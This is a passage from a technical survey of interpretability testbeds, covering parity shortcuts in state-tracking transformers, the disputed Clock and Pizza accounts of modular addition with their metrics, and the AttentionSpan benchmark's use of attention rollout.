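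For three objects, the corresponding classes are the two parities, each containing three states, and the models' exact accuracy was about 33%. Parity is therefore one example of a more general shortcut. A classifier based on detecting parity heads would miss a model that uses the same shortcut on a different set of actions.

Zhang and Li then shuffled the earlier actions to see whether the models' predictions depended on their order. In 28 models, shuffling hardly changed the predictions at positions beyond the range of exact tracking. At those positions, the models seem to keep a running tally without usefully combining neighbouring actions. This suggests that a single label for a whole model can be too coarse, since a model may use order-sensitive composition for the first few positions and only a tally for the rest.

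More training doesn't necessarily fix this. After five million updates, a model for four objects tracked exact states only up to position 9. Between positions 17 and 100, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time. When it did, it also named the correct state 8.28% of the time, close to the 1 in 12 expected from guessing.

The same researchers repeated the three-object experiment on Pythia-160M, using fresh sequences throughout instead of a fixed set. Of three models with random starting weights, one learned parity first and two looked associative, as did one pretrained model. In a separate comparison, they trained eight models from random weights at each of four depths:

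| Layers | Models that learned parity first | Median length of exact tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 5 of 8 | 9 |
| 7 | 7 of 8 | 15 |
| 12 | 7 of 8 | 39 |

The first column fits Li and colleagues' finding that Pythia models tend to learn parity first when they start from random weights. The second column is harder to reconcile with the associative part of their algorithm. If every layer doubled the number of actions combined, seven layers could combine 128 actions. The models had trained for only 10,000 steps and might have improved with more training, but their range grew far more slowly with depth than ideal doubling would allow.

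With five objects, Zhang and Li used a smaller architecture and found no associative models in 36 runs at each of three depths. At each depth, 28 to 33 runs learned parity first, and the others fit neither description. Li and colleagues did find associative models for five objects, so the mix depends heavily on the model and the training. A classifier that does well on one mix could do badly on another, as with the 120 addition models.

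Six recurrent networks took another shortcut on the 60 even permutations of five objects. They went through a stage in which they tracked the positions of only two objects. Knowing those positions leaves three possible states, so their accuracy was close to 1/3. Zhang and Li found a few directions in the activations that held this information. When they replaced the components along those directions with the ones from another sequence, between 90.0% and 99.9% of the later predictions followed the other sequence's two objects. They found no such stage in standard transformers. Still, tracking two objects is an easy strategy to describe, and Li and colleagues' four candidates don't include it.

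### Training a transformer to take one step per layer

None of Li and colleagues' models was sequential, so their results can't show whether a classifier would recognise a sequential model. In 2026, a forum user described trying to train one. The user's first task was a chain of sign changes, but the model could solve it by counting minus signs, much as Li and colleagues' models count odd permutations. The user then switched to the rotations and reflections of a triangle, which form a group with the same structure as the permutations of three objects.

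The sequences contained up to six elements. A model can compose them one step at a time using a 36-entry table that gives the result of any element followed by any other, or it can memorise the answers to all 46,656 sequences of six. According to the user, standard transformers always memorised when they were trained in the usual way, to predict every token. Training only on the final answer worked better, perhaps because it left the earlier positions free to hold intermediate results, but standard transformers still compressed part of the sequential algorithm into their last three layers.

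Combining two changes finally worked for a standard transformer, though not every time. The user made longer sequences more common in the training data, and trained the model on the answer alone until accuracy reached 100% before switching to training on every token. Models that reused the same weights in every layer learned the sequential algorithm more easily, but only when trained on the answer alone.

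To check the result, the user compared two eight-layer models, one trained with this curriculum and one trained normally. The user converted the activations at each layer directly into predictions and looked for the expected intermediate results. These appeared in order in the first model, at layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5. In the second model they never rose above chance, and the final answer was already emerging at layer 3. The user then set the activations to zero at the layer where each intermediate result should be needed, which destroyed the first model's accuracy but not the second's. Zeroing the same positions in later layers did not reduce either model's accuracy.

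This is stronger evidence for a sequential algorithm than a probe would give, because it shows that the model depends on the intermediate results at particular times. But the label "sequential" would be right for most but not all of the first model's steps. Two pairs of results appeared at the same layer, the second result was barely above chance, and the user suspected that the fifth step used a combined lookup table.

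The evidence that the second model memorised its answers is weaker. An associative algorithm also needs only three layers to combine six elements, and it could store its intermediate results in a form that this method can't detect. The measurements rule out a six-step algorithm but don't show which faster one the model used. Testing the model on sequences left out of training would help, since a pure lookup table should fail on them.

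### State tracking in language models

Other work from 2026 suggests that language models may not track states in either of the ways Li and colleagues found. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained models descriptions of boxes, such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", and had them complete a sentence about what one of the boxes contains.

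In CodeLlama-13B, linear probes at the last word before the answer predicted whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy (chance was 50%). Probes that predicted which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30% (chance was about 12%). The box's earlier contents also weren't readable in earlier layers, though they should have been if the model applied the changes one after another. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant objects in parallel once it has identified which box the sentence is about.

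They suggest that the difference from Li and colleagues' results comes from the task. The text names every object that moves, so a model can look the objects up, whereas a permutation only specifies which positions to rearrange. If so, a classifier that had learned to separate associative from parity-associative models would have no correct label here.

In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) found that transformers share few or no useful weights between sequences of different lengths, which suggests that they learn a separate solution for each length. An ideal associative model would use the same method for every length. Ebrahimi and colleagues used different training set-ups from Li and colleagues, so this finding doesn't overturn the earlier labels, but it is a reason to test a classifier on several lengths separately.

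Synthetic data can at least supply the correct states. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) uses sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose underlying state the experimenter knows at every step. One of its tests replaces a model's activations with those from another run, in either the same inferred state or a different one, and compares the effects. The test can show whether a model uses the states a researcher has found in it, but not how the model computes them. To find out how, researchers need a precise description of each candidate algorithm, which they have for the "Clock" and "Pizza" methods of modular addition.

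## Modular addition: a disputed division into two algorithms

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. In 2023, researchers reported that small transformers learn to do this in two ways, called the Clock and the Pizza, and proposed two measurements to tell them apart. In 2025, other researchers argued that the two kinds of transformer use the same algorithm. Nobody built either algorithm into these models, so there is no ground truth to show which view is right.

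In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. The inputs *a* and *b* are whole numbers from 0 to 58, and the answer is the remainder after dividing their sum by 59. For example, 20 + 45 = 65, so the answer is 6. The model gives each possible answer *c* a score, called a logit, and chooses the answer with the highest logit.

### The Clock

Both algorithms start by placing the 59 numbers around a circle, with the number *a* at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/59. The whole number *k* is the circle's frequency. If *k* is 1, the numbers are in their usual order, 6.1° apart. If *k* is 17, each number is 17 places further round than the one before.

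The Clock adds the two angles. With *k* = 1, the number 20 is at 122.0° and 45 is at 274.6°. These add up to 396.6°, which is the same direction as 36.6°, the position of 6.

A network stores each point as a cosine and a sine, so adding angles requires multiplication:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

In the example, this is (−0.530 × 0.080) − (0.848 × −0.997) = 0.803, the cosine of 36.6°. A similar formula gives the sine. The model then compares the result with the position of each possible answer:

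Q_Clock(a, b, c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The logit is 1 for the correct answer, 6, and only slightly lower, 0.994, for 5 and 7. Models get a larger margin by adding the logits from several circles. One of Zhong and colleagues' models used the frequencies 3, 17 and 44. With these, the Clock formula gives 6 a total of 3, and 5 and 7 only 0.69 each.

### The Pizza

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 20 and 45 is (−0.225, −0.075), which lies inside the circle, 0.237 from the centre, at an angle of 198.3°. Doubling this angle gives 396.6°, which is again the position of 6.

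The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. For example, 2 and 4 have the same sum modulo 59 as 20 and 45, but the midpoint of the first pair is at 18.3° and the midpoint of the second is opposite it. Doubling the angles makes the two directions the same.

A network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, which are easy for an MLP to compute. For a midpoint (*x*, *y*), it can use these two quantities as the new coordinates:

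|x| − |y|  and  (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

For 20 and 45, they are 0.151 and 0.105, which give an angle of 35.0°. This is slightly off, but still closer to the angle for 6 (36.6°) than to the angle for 5 (30.5°). Trained networks use more terms than this. In one that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 44 hidden units handled a single circle.

The Pizza's logit formula has an additional factor:

Q_Pizza(a, b, c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

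This factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is the same for every possible answer, so it doesn't change which one wins, but it makes all the logits smaller when *a* and *b* are far apart on the circle. These three pairs all add up to 6:

| a and b | a − b | Clock logit for 6 | Pizza logit for 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | −2 | 1 | 0.994 |
| 20 and 45 | −25 | 1 | 0.237 |
| 18 and 47 | −29 | 1 | 0.027 |

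The numbers 18 and 47 are almost opposite, so their midpoint is very close to the centre, where a small error could completely change its direction. Using several circles helps here too, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be closer on another. With *k* = 17, the factor for 18 and 47 is 0.44.

### Comparing the two models

Zhong and colleagues' Model A is a one-layer transformer with uniform attention, so every head gives both numbers the same weight on every input. Model B has learnable attention. One way to get the products that the Clock needs is for an attention head's weights to depend on one number and the content they multiply to depend on the other. Uniform attention rules this out. The opening of the paper's fourth section accidentally swaps the two models' algorithms.

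The researchers reduced Model A's embeddings to one circle at a time and compared its logits with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance on each of three circles, and the Clock formula about 75%.

Because the two formulas share a factor, the Clock formula would explain much of the variance even in a model that followed the Pizza formula exactly, so this result doesn't mean that Model A is three-quarters Clock. The average of |cos| is 2/π and the average of its square is 1/2, so the squared correlation between the formulas is (2/π)² ÷ (1/2), or about 81%. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, got the same 81% when they fitted each formula to artificial logits made from the other. The evidence that Model A uses the Pizza is therefore that the Pizza formula explains almost all of the variance.

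The models also made different errors when the researchers kept only one of each model's circles. Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got no answers right at certain values of *a* − *b*. Model B's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*.

### Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance

To classify models automatically, Zhong and colleagues turned these observations into two metrics. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two inputs' embeddings, E_a and E_b:

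s = average over (a, b, c) of sim(∂Q/∂E_a, ∂Q/∂E_b)

Here *sim* is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A Pizza uses only the average of the two embeddings, so a small change to either has the same effect and *s* is 1. For the Clock formula, the similarity on one circle is cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)), which averages 0 over all pairs.

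On 100 random triples, Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. Model B is therefore not a pure Pizza, but it is also some way from an ideal Clock.

Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on *a* − *b*:

q = (average spread of the correct logits among pairs with the same a − b) / (their spread over all pairs)

The spread is the standard deviation. In an ideal Pizza, all pairs with the same difference have the same correct logit, so *q* is 0. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

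Distance irrelevance is undefined for an ideal Clock, because its correct logits are all equal and the formula divides zero by zero. Model B has a score only because its logits depart from the Clock formula in a way that depends on *a* + *b*. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the model's last step is imperfect. A high distance irrelevance is therefore evidence against the Pizza, but not specifically for the Clock.

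Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the deciding evidence for a Pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock. They describe 0 to 0.4 as the typical range of distance irrelevance for Pizzas and 0.4 to 1 as the range for Clocks, but they draw the boundary between the two at 0.6. A classifier would label a model that scores 0.5 a Clock if it followed the ranges and a Pizza if it followed the cutoff.

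### Varying the attention rate

The researchers also trained models between A and B. They replaced each head's attention pattern *M* with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where *J* is a table of ones and α is the attention rate. Setting α to 0 gives Model A, and setting it to 1 gives Model B.

Models with low attention rates mostly scored as Pizzas and those with high rates as Clocks, with a fairly sharp transition. In wider models, the transition came at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the MLP more capable but helps attention less, because an attention weight is still a single number. Some models scored in between, perhaps because they used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

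This result covers only models that arranged the numbers in circles, which were 34% of the one-layer models and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those algorithms for later work. A classifier limited to the labels "Clock" and "Pizza" would have no established correct label for about two-thirds of the one-layer models.

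### Why the architecture is a poor label

The researchers knew only each model's architecture in advance. They inferred the algorithm from measurements, and there is good evidence that Model A uses the Pizza algorithm. But this doesn't mean that every model with uniform attention uses the Pizza algorithm or that every model with learnable attention uses the Clock algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues found a counterexample themselves. After several tries, they trained a model with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024 that had a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. By their definitions it is a Pizza, but a test that took its labels from the architecture would mark "Pizza" as the wrong answer. The label may also change during training. In another model with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and then gradually disappeared.

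Architecture labels are especially unsuitable for testing a classifier that uses attention patterns. Such a classifier could separate Model A from Model B perfectly just by checking whether attention is always uniform. Since Model A's attention pattern is the same for every input, it contains no information about what the MLP does.

Using the two metrics as labels instead would only test whether a new classifier agrees with an older one.

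### The approximate Chinese Remainder account

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that Clocks and Pizzas are two versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

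The theorem doesn't help directly with 59, because 59 is prime, but a neuron that responds to one frequency can narrow down the answer in a similar way. On the circle with *k* = 17, numbers that differ by 7 are next to each other, because 17 × 7 is one more than a multiple of 59. A neuron that responds most strongly to the answer 6 therefore also responds strongly to 58 and 13, and slightly less to 51 and 20. With *k* = 3, the nearby numbers are 45 and 26, then 25 and 46, so 6 is the only number in both groups.

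McCracken and colleagues call these groups approximate cosets, and the whole procedure the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. They prove that a network needs few frequencies. If it draws *m* frequencies at random for a modulus *n*, and

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then the correct logit beats every other by more than δ*m*, with a probability of at least ρ. For *n* = 59, five frequencies are enough for a 90% chance that the correct answer gets a logit of 5 and every other answer gets less than 4.5.

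To test the account, they trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In the first layer, almost every neuron's input was close to the sum of two waves, one depending on *a* and the other on *b*:

cos(wa + φ_a) + cos(wb + φ_b)

The phases φ set where each wave peaks. Transformers with uniform attention and transformers with learnable attention both fitted this description. In both, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

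This shows that the models have something in common, but they could still differ in important ways. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could compute the features their algorithm needs. They compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer uses a linked list or a queue. They also note that their theorem about approximate cosets applies to any neuron that computes a wave, so it couldn't distinguish a Clock from a Pizza.

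Their account therefore mostly divides strategies more coarsely. It is enough to predict how many frequencies a model will learn, but not whether the model is less confident about 18 + 47 than about 2 + 4.

### Disc and torus

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the two architectures also represent the numbers in the same way. The paper starts from the same two-wave description of a neuron and examines the shape that a whole group of neurons with the same frequency forms.

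If each neuron's two waves have the same phase, the group's activity depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice their midpoint. The possible midpoints fill a disc, as in the Pizza. If the phases are unrelated, the group's activity encodes the positions of *a* and *b* separately. These specify a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one giving the position around the ring and the other the position around the tube.

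The disc is a flattened torus, and the flattening loses information because many different pairs of opposite numbers end up at or near the centre. The Clock should instead produce a circle, with one position for each value of *a* + *b* and nothing in the middle.

The researchers downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained models and examined one group of neurons in each. In both models, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed a disc. This is the most direct evidence against the original division, because it shows a Pizza-like first layer in a model that Zhong and colleagues presented as a Clock.

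They then trained 703 networks of each of four architectures, or 2,812 in total. The architectures were the two kinds of transformer, MLPs that add the two embeddings, and MLPs that concatenate them (place one after the other). The main text could be read as giving 703 as the total, but two appendices specify 703 of each architecture.

For every neuron, the researchers recorded the pair (*a*, *b*) that activated it most. If the two phases match, this pair has *a* = *b*. They compared the architectures using maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and, in the form used here, at most about 1.41.

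The distance between the two kinds of transformer was 0.0237 when the researchers used the peak of each neuron's activity, and 0.0181 when they used the centre. An appendix gives 0.0338 and 0.0210 for the same comparisons. All four distances are small compared with those between the transformers and the concatenating MLPs, which formed a torus. Those distances ranged from 0.17 to 0.21.

### Limits of the geometric evidence

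Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues state that the Clock's representation "does not occur naturally in practice". Their theorem can't establish this, because it excludes the Clock by assuming that every neuron is a sum of one wave in *a* and one in *b*. The claim depends on how well real neurons fit that assumption.

Most first-layer neurons fit well, but some in the learnable-attention models also contained a term that depends on *a* + *b*, as the Clock would require. The researchers saw the term's effect only in this architecture and concluded that attention was acting as a weak non-linearity. A few such neurons would hardly affect a distribution that pools neurons from hundreds of models, but they could still affect what a model does.

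A similar first layer also doesn't guarantee similar outputs. If a model used only a disc, pairs near the centre should have smaller logits, but Model B's correct logits hardly depended on *a* − *b*. The Clock-like terms may compensate for the disc's smaller logits near the centre. One way to test this would be to remove those terms and measure distance irrelevance again.

In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a short summary of their case, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues describe both architectures as mixtures, with Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like terms in later layers and the logits. If they are right, a classifier should report where each pattern appears and how strongly.

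### The older metrics on the new networks

In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also tried Zhong and colleagues' metrics on the new networks. They calculated gradient symmetricity over every combination of *a*, *b* and *c* instead of a sample of 100. This table shows the maximum mean discrepancy between architectures on each measure:

| Architectures compared | Peak positions | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
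|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform and learnable attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Uniform attention and adding MLP | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Learnable attention and adding MLP | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Uniform attention and concatenating MLP | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Learnable attention and concatenating MLP | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |

The researchers conclude that the two kinds of transformer are very close under all the metrics. The transformers are closer to each other than to either MLP, but the difference of 0.775 is more than half the maximum, and the researchers label it a "very strong difference" in their table. Even the smaller difference in distance irrelevance was far too large to be due to chance.

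However, the scores of the two kinds of transformer overlapped, so neither metric was always enough to identify a model's architecture. Maximum mean discrepancy also reflects how little two groups overlap, and two groups can overlap very little even when the gap between their scores is small. The older metrics therefore measure an average difference between the architectures, but they don't show that the models divide into two distinct types.

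The concatenating MLPs are another problem for a classifier with only two labels. It would call them Clocks because they had high distance irrelevance and low gradient symmetricity, but their first layer forms a torus and doesn't add the angles. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that the logits of such networks resembled a Clock's but didn't quite match them.

Sager and colleagues use the metric more cautiously. Their networks also receive the two inputs side by side and scored 0.976 to 0.990 on distance irrelevance. Adding the Pizza formula to a fit based on the Clock's terms explained at most another 0.12% of the variance in the logits, compared with 19% for an artificial Pizza. Together, these results are good evidence that the networks don't use the Pizza.

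### The dispute in 2026

Zhong and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply, and papers from 2026 differ in which account they use. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard trained transformer as a Clock. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* takes the geometric account as established and uses it to predict which small changes to the embeddings will cause errors. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) mentions both the division into two algorithms and the attempt to unify them, but does not choose between these accounts.

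*Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid, 2026) provides new evidence on the transformer in which Neel Nanda and colleagues originally found the Clock. That transformer has learnable attention and adds modulo 113. The researchers calculated how one frequency's part of the MLP's output would change if they moved one input's position around a tiny circle.

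In an ideal Clock, the output would also trace a circle, because multiplying by a fixed point on the circle only rotates the path. In the trained model, the output usually traced an ellipse. The median ratio of the ellipse's length to its width ranged from 1.87 to 2.61 across the five main frequencies.

The Pizza formula predicts a ratio of 2. It keeps the midpoint's distance from the centre but doubles its angle, so it stretches movement around the centre twice as much as movement towards or away from it. On this measure, the original Clock model looks more like a Pizza. At one frequency, the output traced its path in reverse only at or next to pairs of opposite numbers, where the Pizza algorithm works poorly.

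This result isn't conclusive, because other computations could produce similar ratios and the test uses input positions that the model never encounters. But it fits the geometric finding that a model can have learnable attention and still rely heavily on the midpoint.

The evidence as a whole suggests that the two kinds of transformer differ in degree. Both seem to use the midpoint, and those with learnable attention also seem to do some of the multiplication that the Clock requires. Whether they use different algorithms depends on how much multiplication is enough to count as the Clock. For most of these models, a classifier's "Clock" or "Pizza" label can't yet be marked right or wrong with much confidence.

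Researchers can still check the classifier's predictions. If it labels a model a Pizza, the model's correct logits should shrink as *a* and *b* move apart on its circles, and noise should cause the most errors when the two are nearly opposite. Researchers could also use strict IIT to train two sets of transformers with the same architecture, one to store the midpoint and the other the summed angle. That would supply the independent labels this testbed lacks. AttentionSpan, a testbed for attention patterns, instead compares a model's attention with the tokens a solver needs.

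## AttentionSpan: attention compared with the tokens a solver needs

AttentionSpan is a set of tasks that test whether a language model attends to the information it needs. In *Attend or Perish*, Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) wrote a solver for each task that records which earlier tokens each answer token depends on, then compared these records with the attention of trained models. The models have no planted algorithm. The ground truth is only a list of tokens, so it can help show whether a model read the right information, but not what the model did with it.

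### Six tasks and their reference maps

| Task | Example input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| String reversal | A B C D = | D C B A |
| Long addition (lowest digit first) | 1240 + 4335 + 3440 = | 8916 |
| Long multiplication (lowest digit first) | 9900 * 9900 = | 1980 + 0198 + 0000 + 0000 = 1089 |
| Flip-flop (track the bits in a small memory) | w 0 1 i 0 1 f 0 0 r 0 0 f 0 0 r 0 | 1 |
| Value assignment (translate with a table) | B1 E0 D1 A1 C0 ABBED | 11101 |
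| Successor (keep counting) | 234 | 235 236 237 |

Spiegel and colleagues call the solver's record a reference attention map. This is the map for reversing ABCD, with a row for each token the model has to predict and a column for each token it can read at that point:

| Next token | A | B | C | D | = | D | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | | | |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
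| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns are the model's own output, which it can read as soon as it has written it.

The researchers describe the maps as independent of how a model implements the algorithm because, they say, the marked tokens are always crucial. That is convincing for reversal, where each character of the answer has a single source, but less so for the flip-flop task. The example above writes a 1 to register 0, ignores an instruction, flips the bit to 0, reads it, flips it again and reads it a second time. A model could find the final value by starting from the write and applying both flips, or by starting from the 0 printed at the first read and applying only the later flip. Both methods are correct but need different tokens, so a map based on one will undercount the relevant attention in a model that uses the other.

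### Attention rollout

A transformer has many layers with many heads each, so there is no single attention pattern to compare with the map. Spiegel and colleagues combined the patterns with attention rollout, a method from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. It treats each attention weight as the proportion of information that moves from one position to another:

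A_l = ½W_l + ½I

R = A_L · A_(L−1) · … · A_1

W_l is the attention pattern of layer *l*, averaged over its heads. The identity matrix I stands for the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward. Multiplying the matrices adds up all the routes from an input token to a final position. Suppose the last position attends to token 5 with weight 0.8 in the second layer, and token 5 attends to token 1 with weight 0.6 in the first. After halving, this route carries 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 of the information.

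Each row of R sums to 1. A model's score is the share of the row that falls on the needed tokens, averaged over the tokens it predicts:

score = average over predicted tokens i of Σ R(i, j), for every token j that i needs

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb was singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout's advantage nearly disappeared in a sentiment classifier, where they compared both methods with gradients instead. The correlations there were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

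Even a model that does the task perfectly, with one head that attends only to the right character, can score near zero. Spiegel and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B, an open language model with 32 heads in each layer. If the other 31 heads in the layer attend elsewhere, averaging the heads reduces the character's weight to 1/32, and the residual term halves it to 1/64, or about 0.016.

### What uniform attention would score

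In the reversal example, a single layer that spreads its attention evenly would give the needed token 1/5, 1/6, 1/7 and 1/8 of its attention in the four rows, since the number of readable tokens grows from five to eight. The average, 0.159, is a baseline for judging the score.

Rollout over many layers gives a different answer. With uniform attention in all 16 layers, the number in Llama-3.2-1B, the formula gives:

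| Next token | One layer, attention only | Rollout over 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.200 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.167 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.143 | 0.035 |
| A | 0.125 | 0.950 |
| Average | 0.159 | 0.248 |

Almost all of the score comes from the last row, where the needed token happens to be the first in the sequence. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so every layer moves some of the weight towards the start and none towards the end. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that, with a causal mask, each token's context converges exponentially towards the first token as layers are added. A start token placed before the A would absorb most of the weight and lower the average score for uniform attention from 0.248 to 0.013.

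Abnar and Zuidema had tested only transformers without this mask. They warned that rollout would be biased towards early tokens in models with it, and recommended first normalising for how many tokens each position can read. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) proposes a rollout that matches gradients and blanking-out much better in pretrained models. But it measures the average effect of a token's position over many texts, so it can't simply replace the AttentionSpan score, which concerns particular tokens in particular inputs.

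### Accurate models with low scores

Spiegel and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama model on each task, and also trained the same architecture from random weights. These are the results on inputs of the same length as the training data:

| Task | From scratch: accuracy | From scratch: score | Fine-tuned: accuracy | Fine-tuned: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String reversal | 5.21% | 0.058 | 95.83% | 0.084 |
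| Long addition | 9.37% | 0.171 | 96.87% | 0.138 |
| Long multiplication | 18% | 0.130 | 86% | 0.043 |
| Flip-flop | 68.75% | 0.013 | 100% | 0.185 |
| Value assignment | 4.17% | 0.306 | 100% | 0.167 |
| Successor | 100% | 0.407 | 100% | 0.443 |

In three of the six tasks, the much less accurate model had the higher score. The most striking case is value assignment, where a model that was nearly always wrong scored 0.306 and one that was always right scored 0.167. A classifier that labelled a model "uses the table" when its score passed a threshold between those two scores would label the wrong model.

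Part of the gap may come from the prompts. The fine-tuned models saw an instruction and worked examples before each problem, and the models trained from scratch did not. A value-assignment problem of the training size has a table of five pairs and a string of five symbols, or 15 characters. If the map marks three tokens for each output (the symbol, its entry in the table and the value beside it), attention spread evenly in one layer would score about 0.178. With another 100 tokens in front of the problem, it would score about 0.026. On those assumptions, the inaccurate model's score was 1.7 times its even-attention baseline and the accurate model's was more than 6 times its own, so the accurate model ranks higher once the baselines are taken into account.

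The AttentionSpan paper cautions that a model can execute an algorithm robustly without confining its attention to the needed tokens. The model can spread attention over irrelevant tokens and still work reliably if what it reads there hardly changes the head's output. The paper also argues that a model that doesn't attend to the relevant tokens at all cannot be using the correct algorithm. This is reasonable where only those tokens hold the information, but rollout makes it hard to establish that attention is absent rather than diluted.

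### Attention when the models made mistakes

Accuracy and attention scores both fell on longer inputs, with accuracy often falling to zero. On value assignment, the fine-tuned model's attention score dropped from 0.167 to 0.038 and its accuracy from 100% to 0%. Uniform attention would also score lower on longer inputs, so the drop in attention score doesn't by itself explain the errors.

Comparing right and wrong answers within the longer inputs is more informative. Spiegel and colleagues did this for the three tasks on which the fine-tuned model still got a substantial share right:

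| Task | Accuracy on new inputs | Score when right | Score when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| String reversal | 53.83% | 0.0455 | 0.0236 |
| Successor | 65.73% | 0.4141 | 0.3685 |
| Flip-flop | 99.2% | 0.1948 | 0.3829 |

For string reversal, the model put about half as much attention on the needed tokens when it answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. The researchers state that sequence length does not compromise this comparison, but the strings ranged from 11 to 50 characters. In the simple one-layer calculation without a prompt, uniform attention scores 0.045 on a string of 15 characters and 0.015 on one of 45. The model probably made more mistakes on long strings, in which case length alone could lower the scores for wrong answers. Comparing right and wrong answers on strings of the same length would show whether length explains the difference.

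On the flip-flop task, the model put almost twice as much attention on the needed tokens when it answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. One explanation is that it found the right instructions but combined them wrongly, because it also has to work out whether the number of flips is odd or even. Another is that sequences with many relevant flips are harder and also have more tokens marked as needed, which would raise the score whatever the model did. Both explanations suggest that a high score is weak evidence that the model carried out the procedure.

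The flip-flop figures also need some caution because they rest on the 0.8% of sequences that the model got wrong. They don't fit the paper's overall score for the same model on new inputs, which is 0.1461. An average over right and wrong answers should lie between 0.1948 and 0.3829, so the two sets of figures probably come from different samples or calculations.

### The revised version

Spiegel and colleagues revised the paper in July 2025. The new version drops the successor task and the comparison of flip-flop errors, covers three models instead of one, and reports 93.95% instead of 100% for the fine-tuned model on value assignment. The models trained from scratch now appear only in an appendix, where the column for accuracy on new inputs repeats the first version's attention scores, including the 0.306. The first version is therefore the better source for the contrast between 0.306 and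 0.167.

The revision also adds an intervention, which is better evidence than the correlations. The researchers ranked the heads by how much attention they gave to the needed tokens on ordinary inputs. They then ran the model on longer inputs and added a constant, typically between 0.3 and 2.0, to the top heads' attention on those tokens. Accuracy rose by up to 90 percentage points.

This works only if the rest of the model can still use the information, so the main problem for those inputs was finding the right tokens. However, the intervention also does part of the task. In string reversal, knowing which character to copy next is nearly the whole problem, and the reference map supplies that. The researchers also chose the number of heads and the constant that gave the largest improvement.

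In value assignment, the heads seemed to divide the pattern between them, and adding attention everywhere did not help. The researchers instead strengthened a head's attention to a needed token only where it was already above a threshold. A classifier that requires one head to show the whole reference map would miss a pattern split across heads.

### Why bracket-matching models can attend almost anywhere

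The AttentionSpan results might just reflect a crude score. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* makes a more general objection that applies to the attention patterns themselves. Its nested-bracket task uses several bracket types, so after "[" the only valid closing bracket is "]".

The paper proves that a certain two-layer transformer can predict perfectly at every length only if it satisfies a balance condition. A matched pair such as "( )" has no effect on what may come next, so the opening and closing brackets must cancel in the second attention layer:

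u(open) + u(close) = 0

Here *u* is a bracket's unnormalised attention weight multiplied by the vector the head reads from that bracket. This is what the bracket adds to the layer's output before normalisation.

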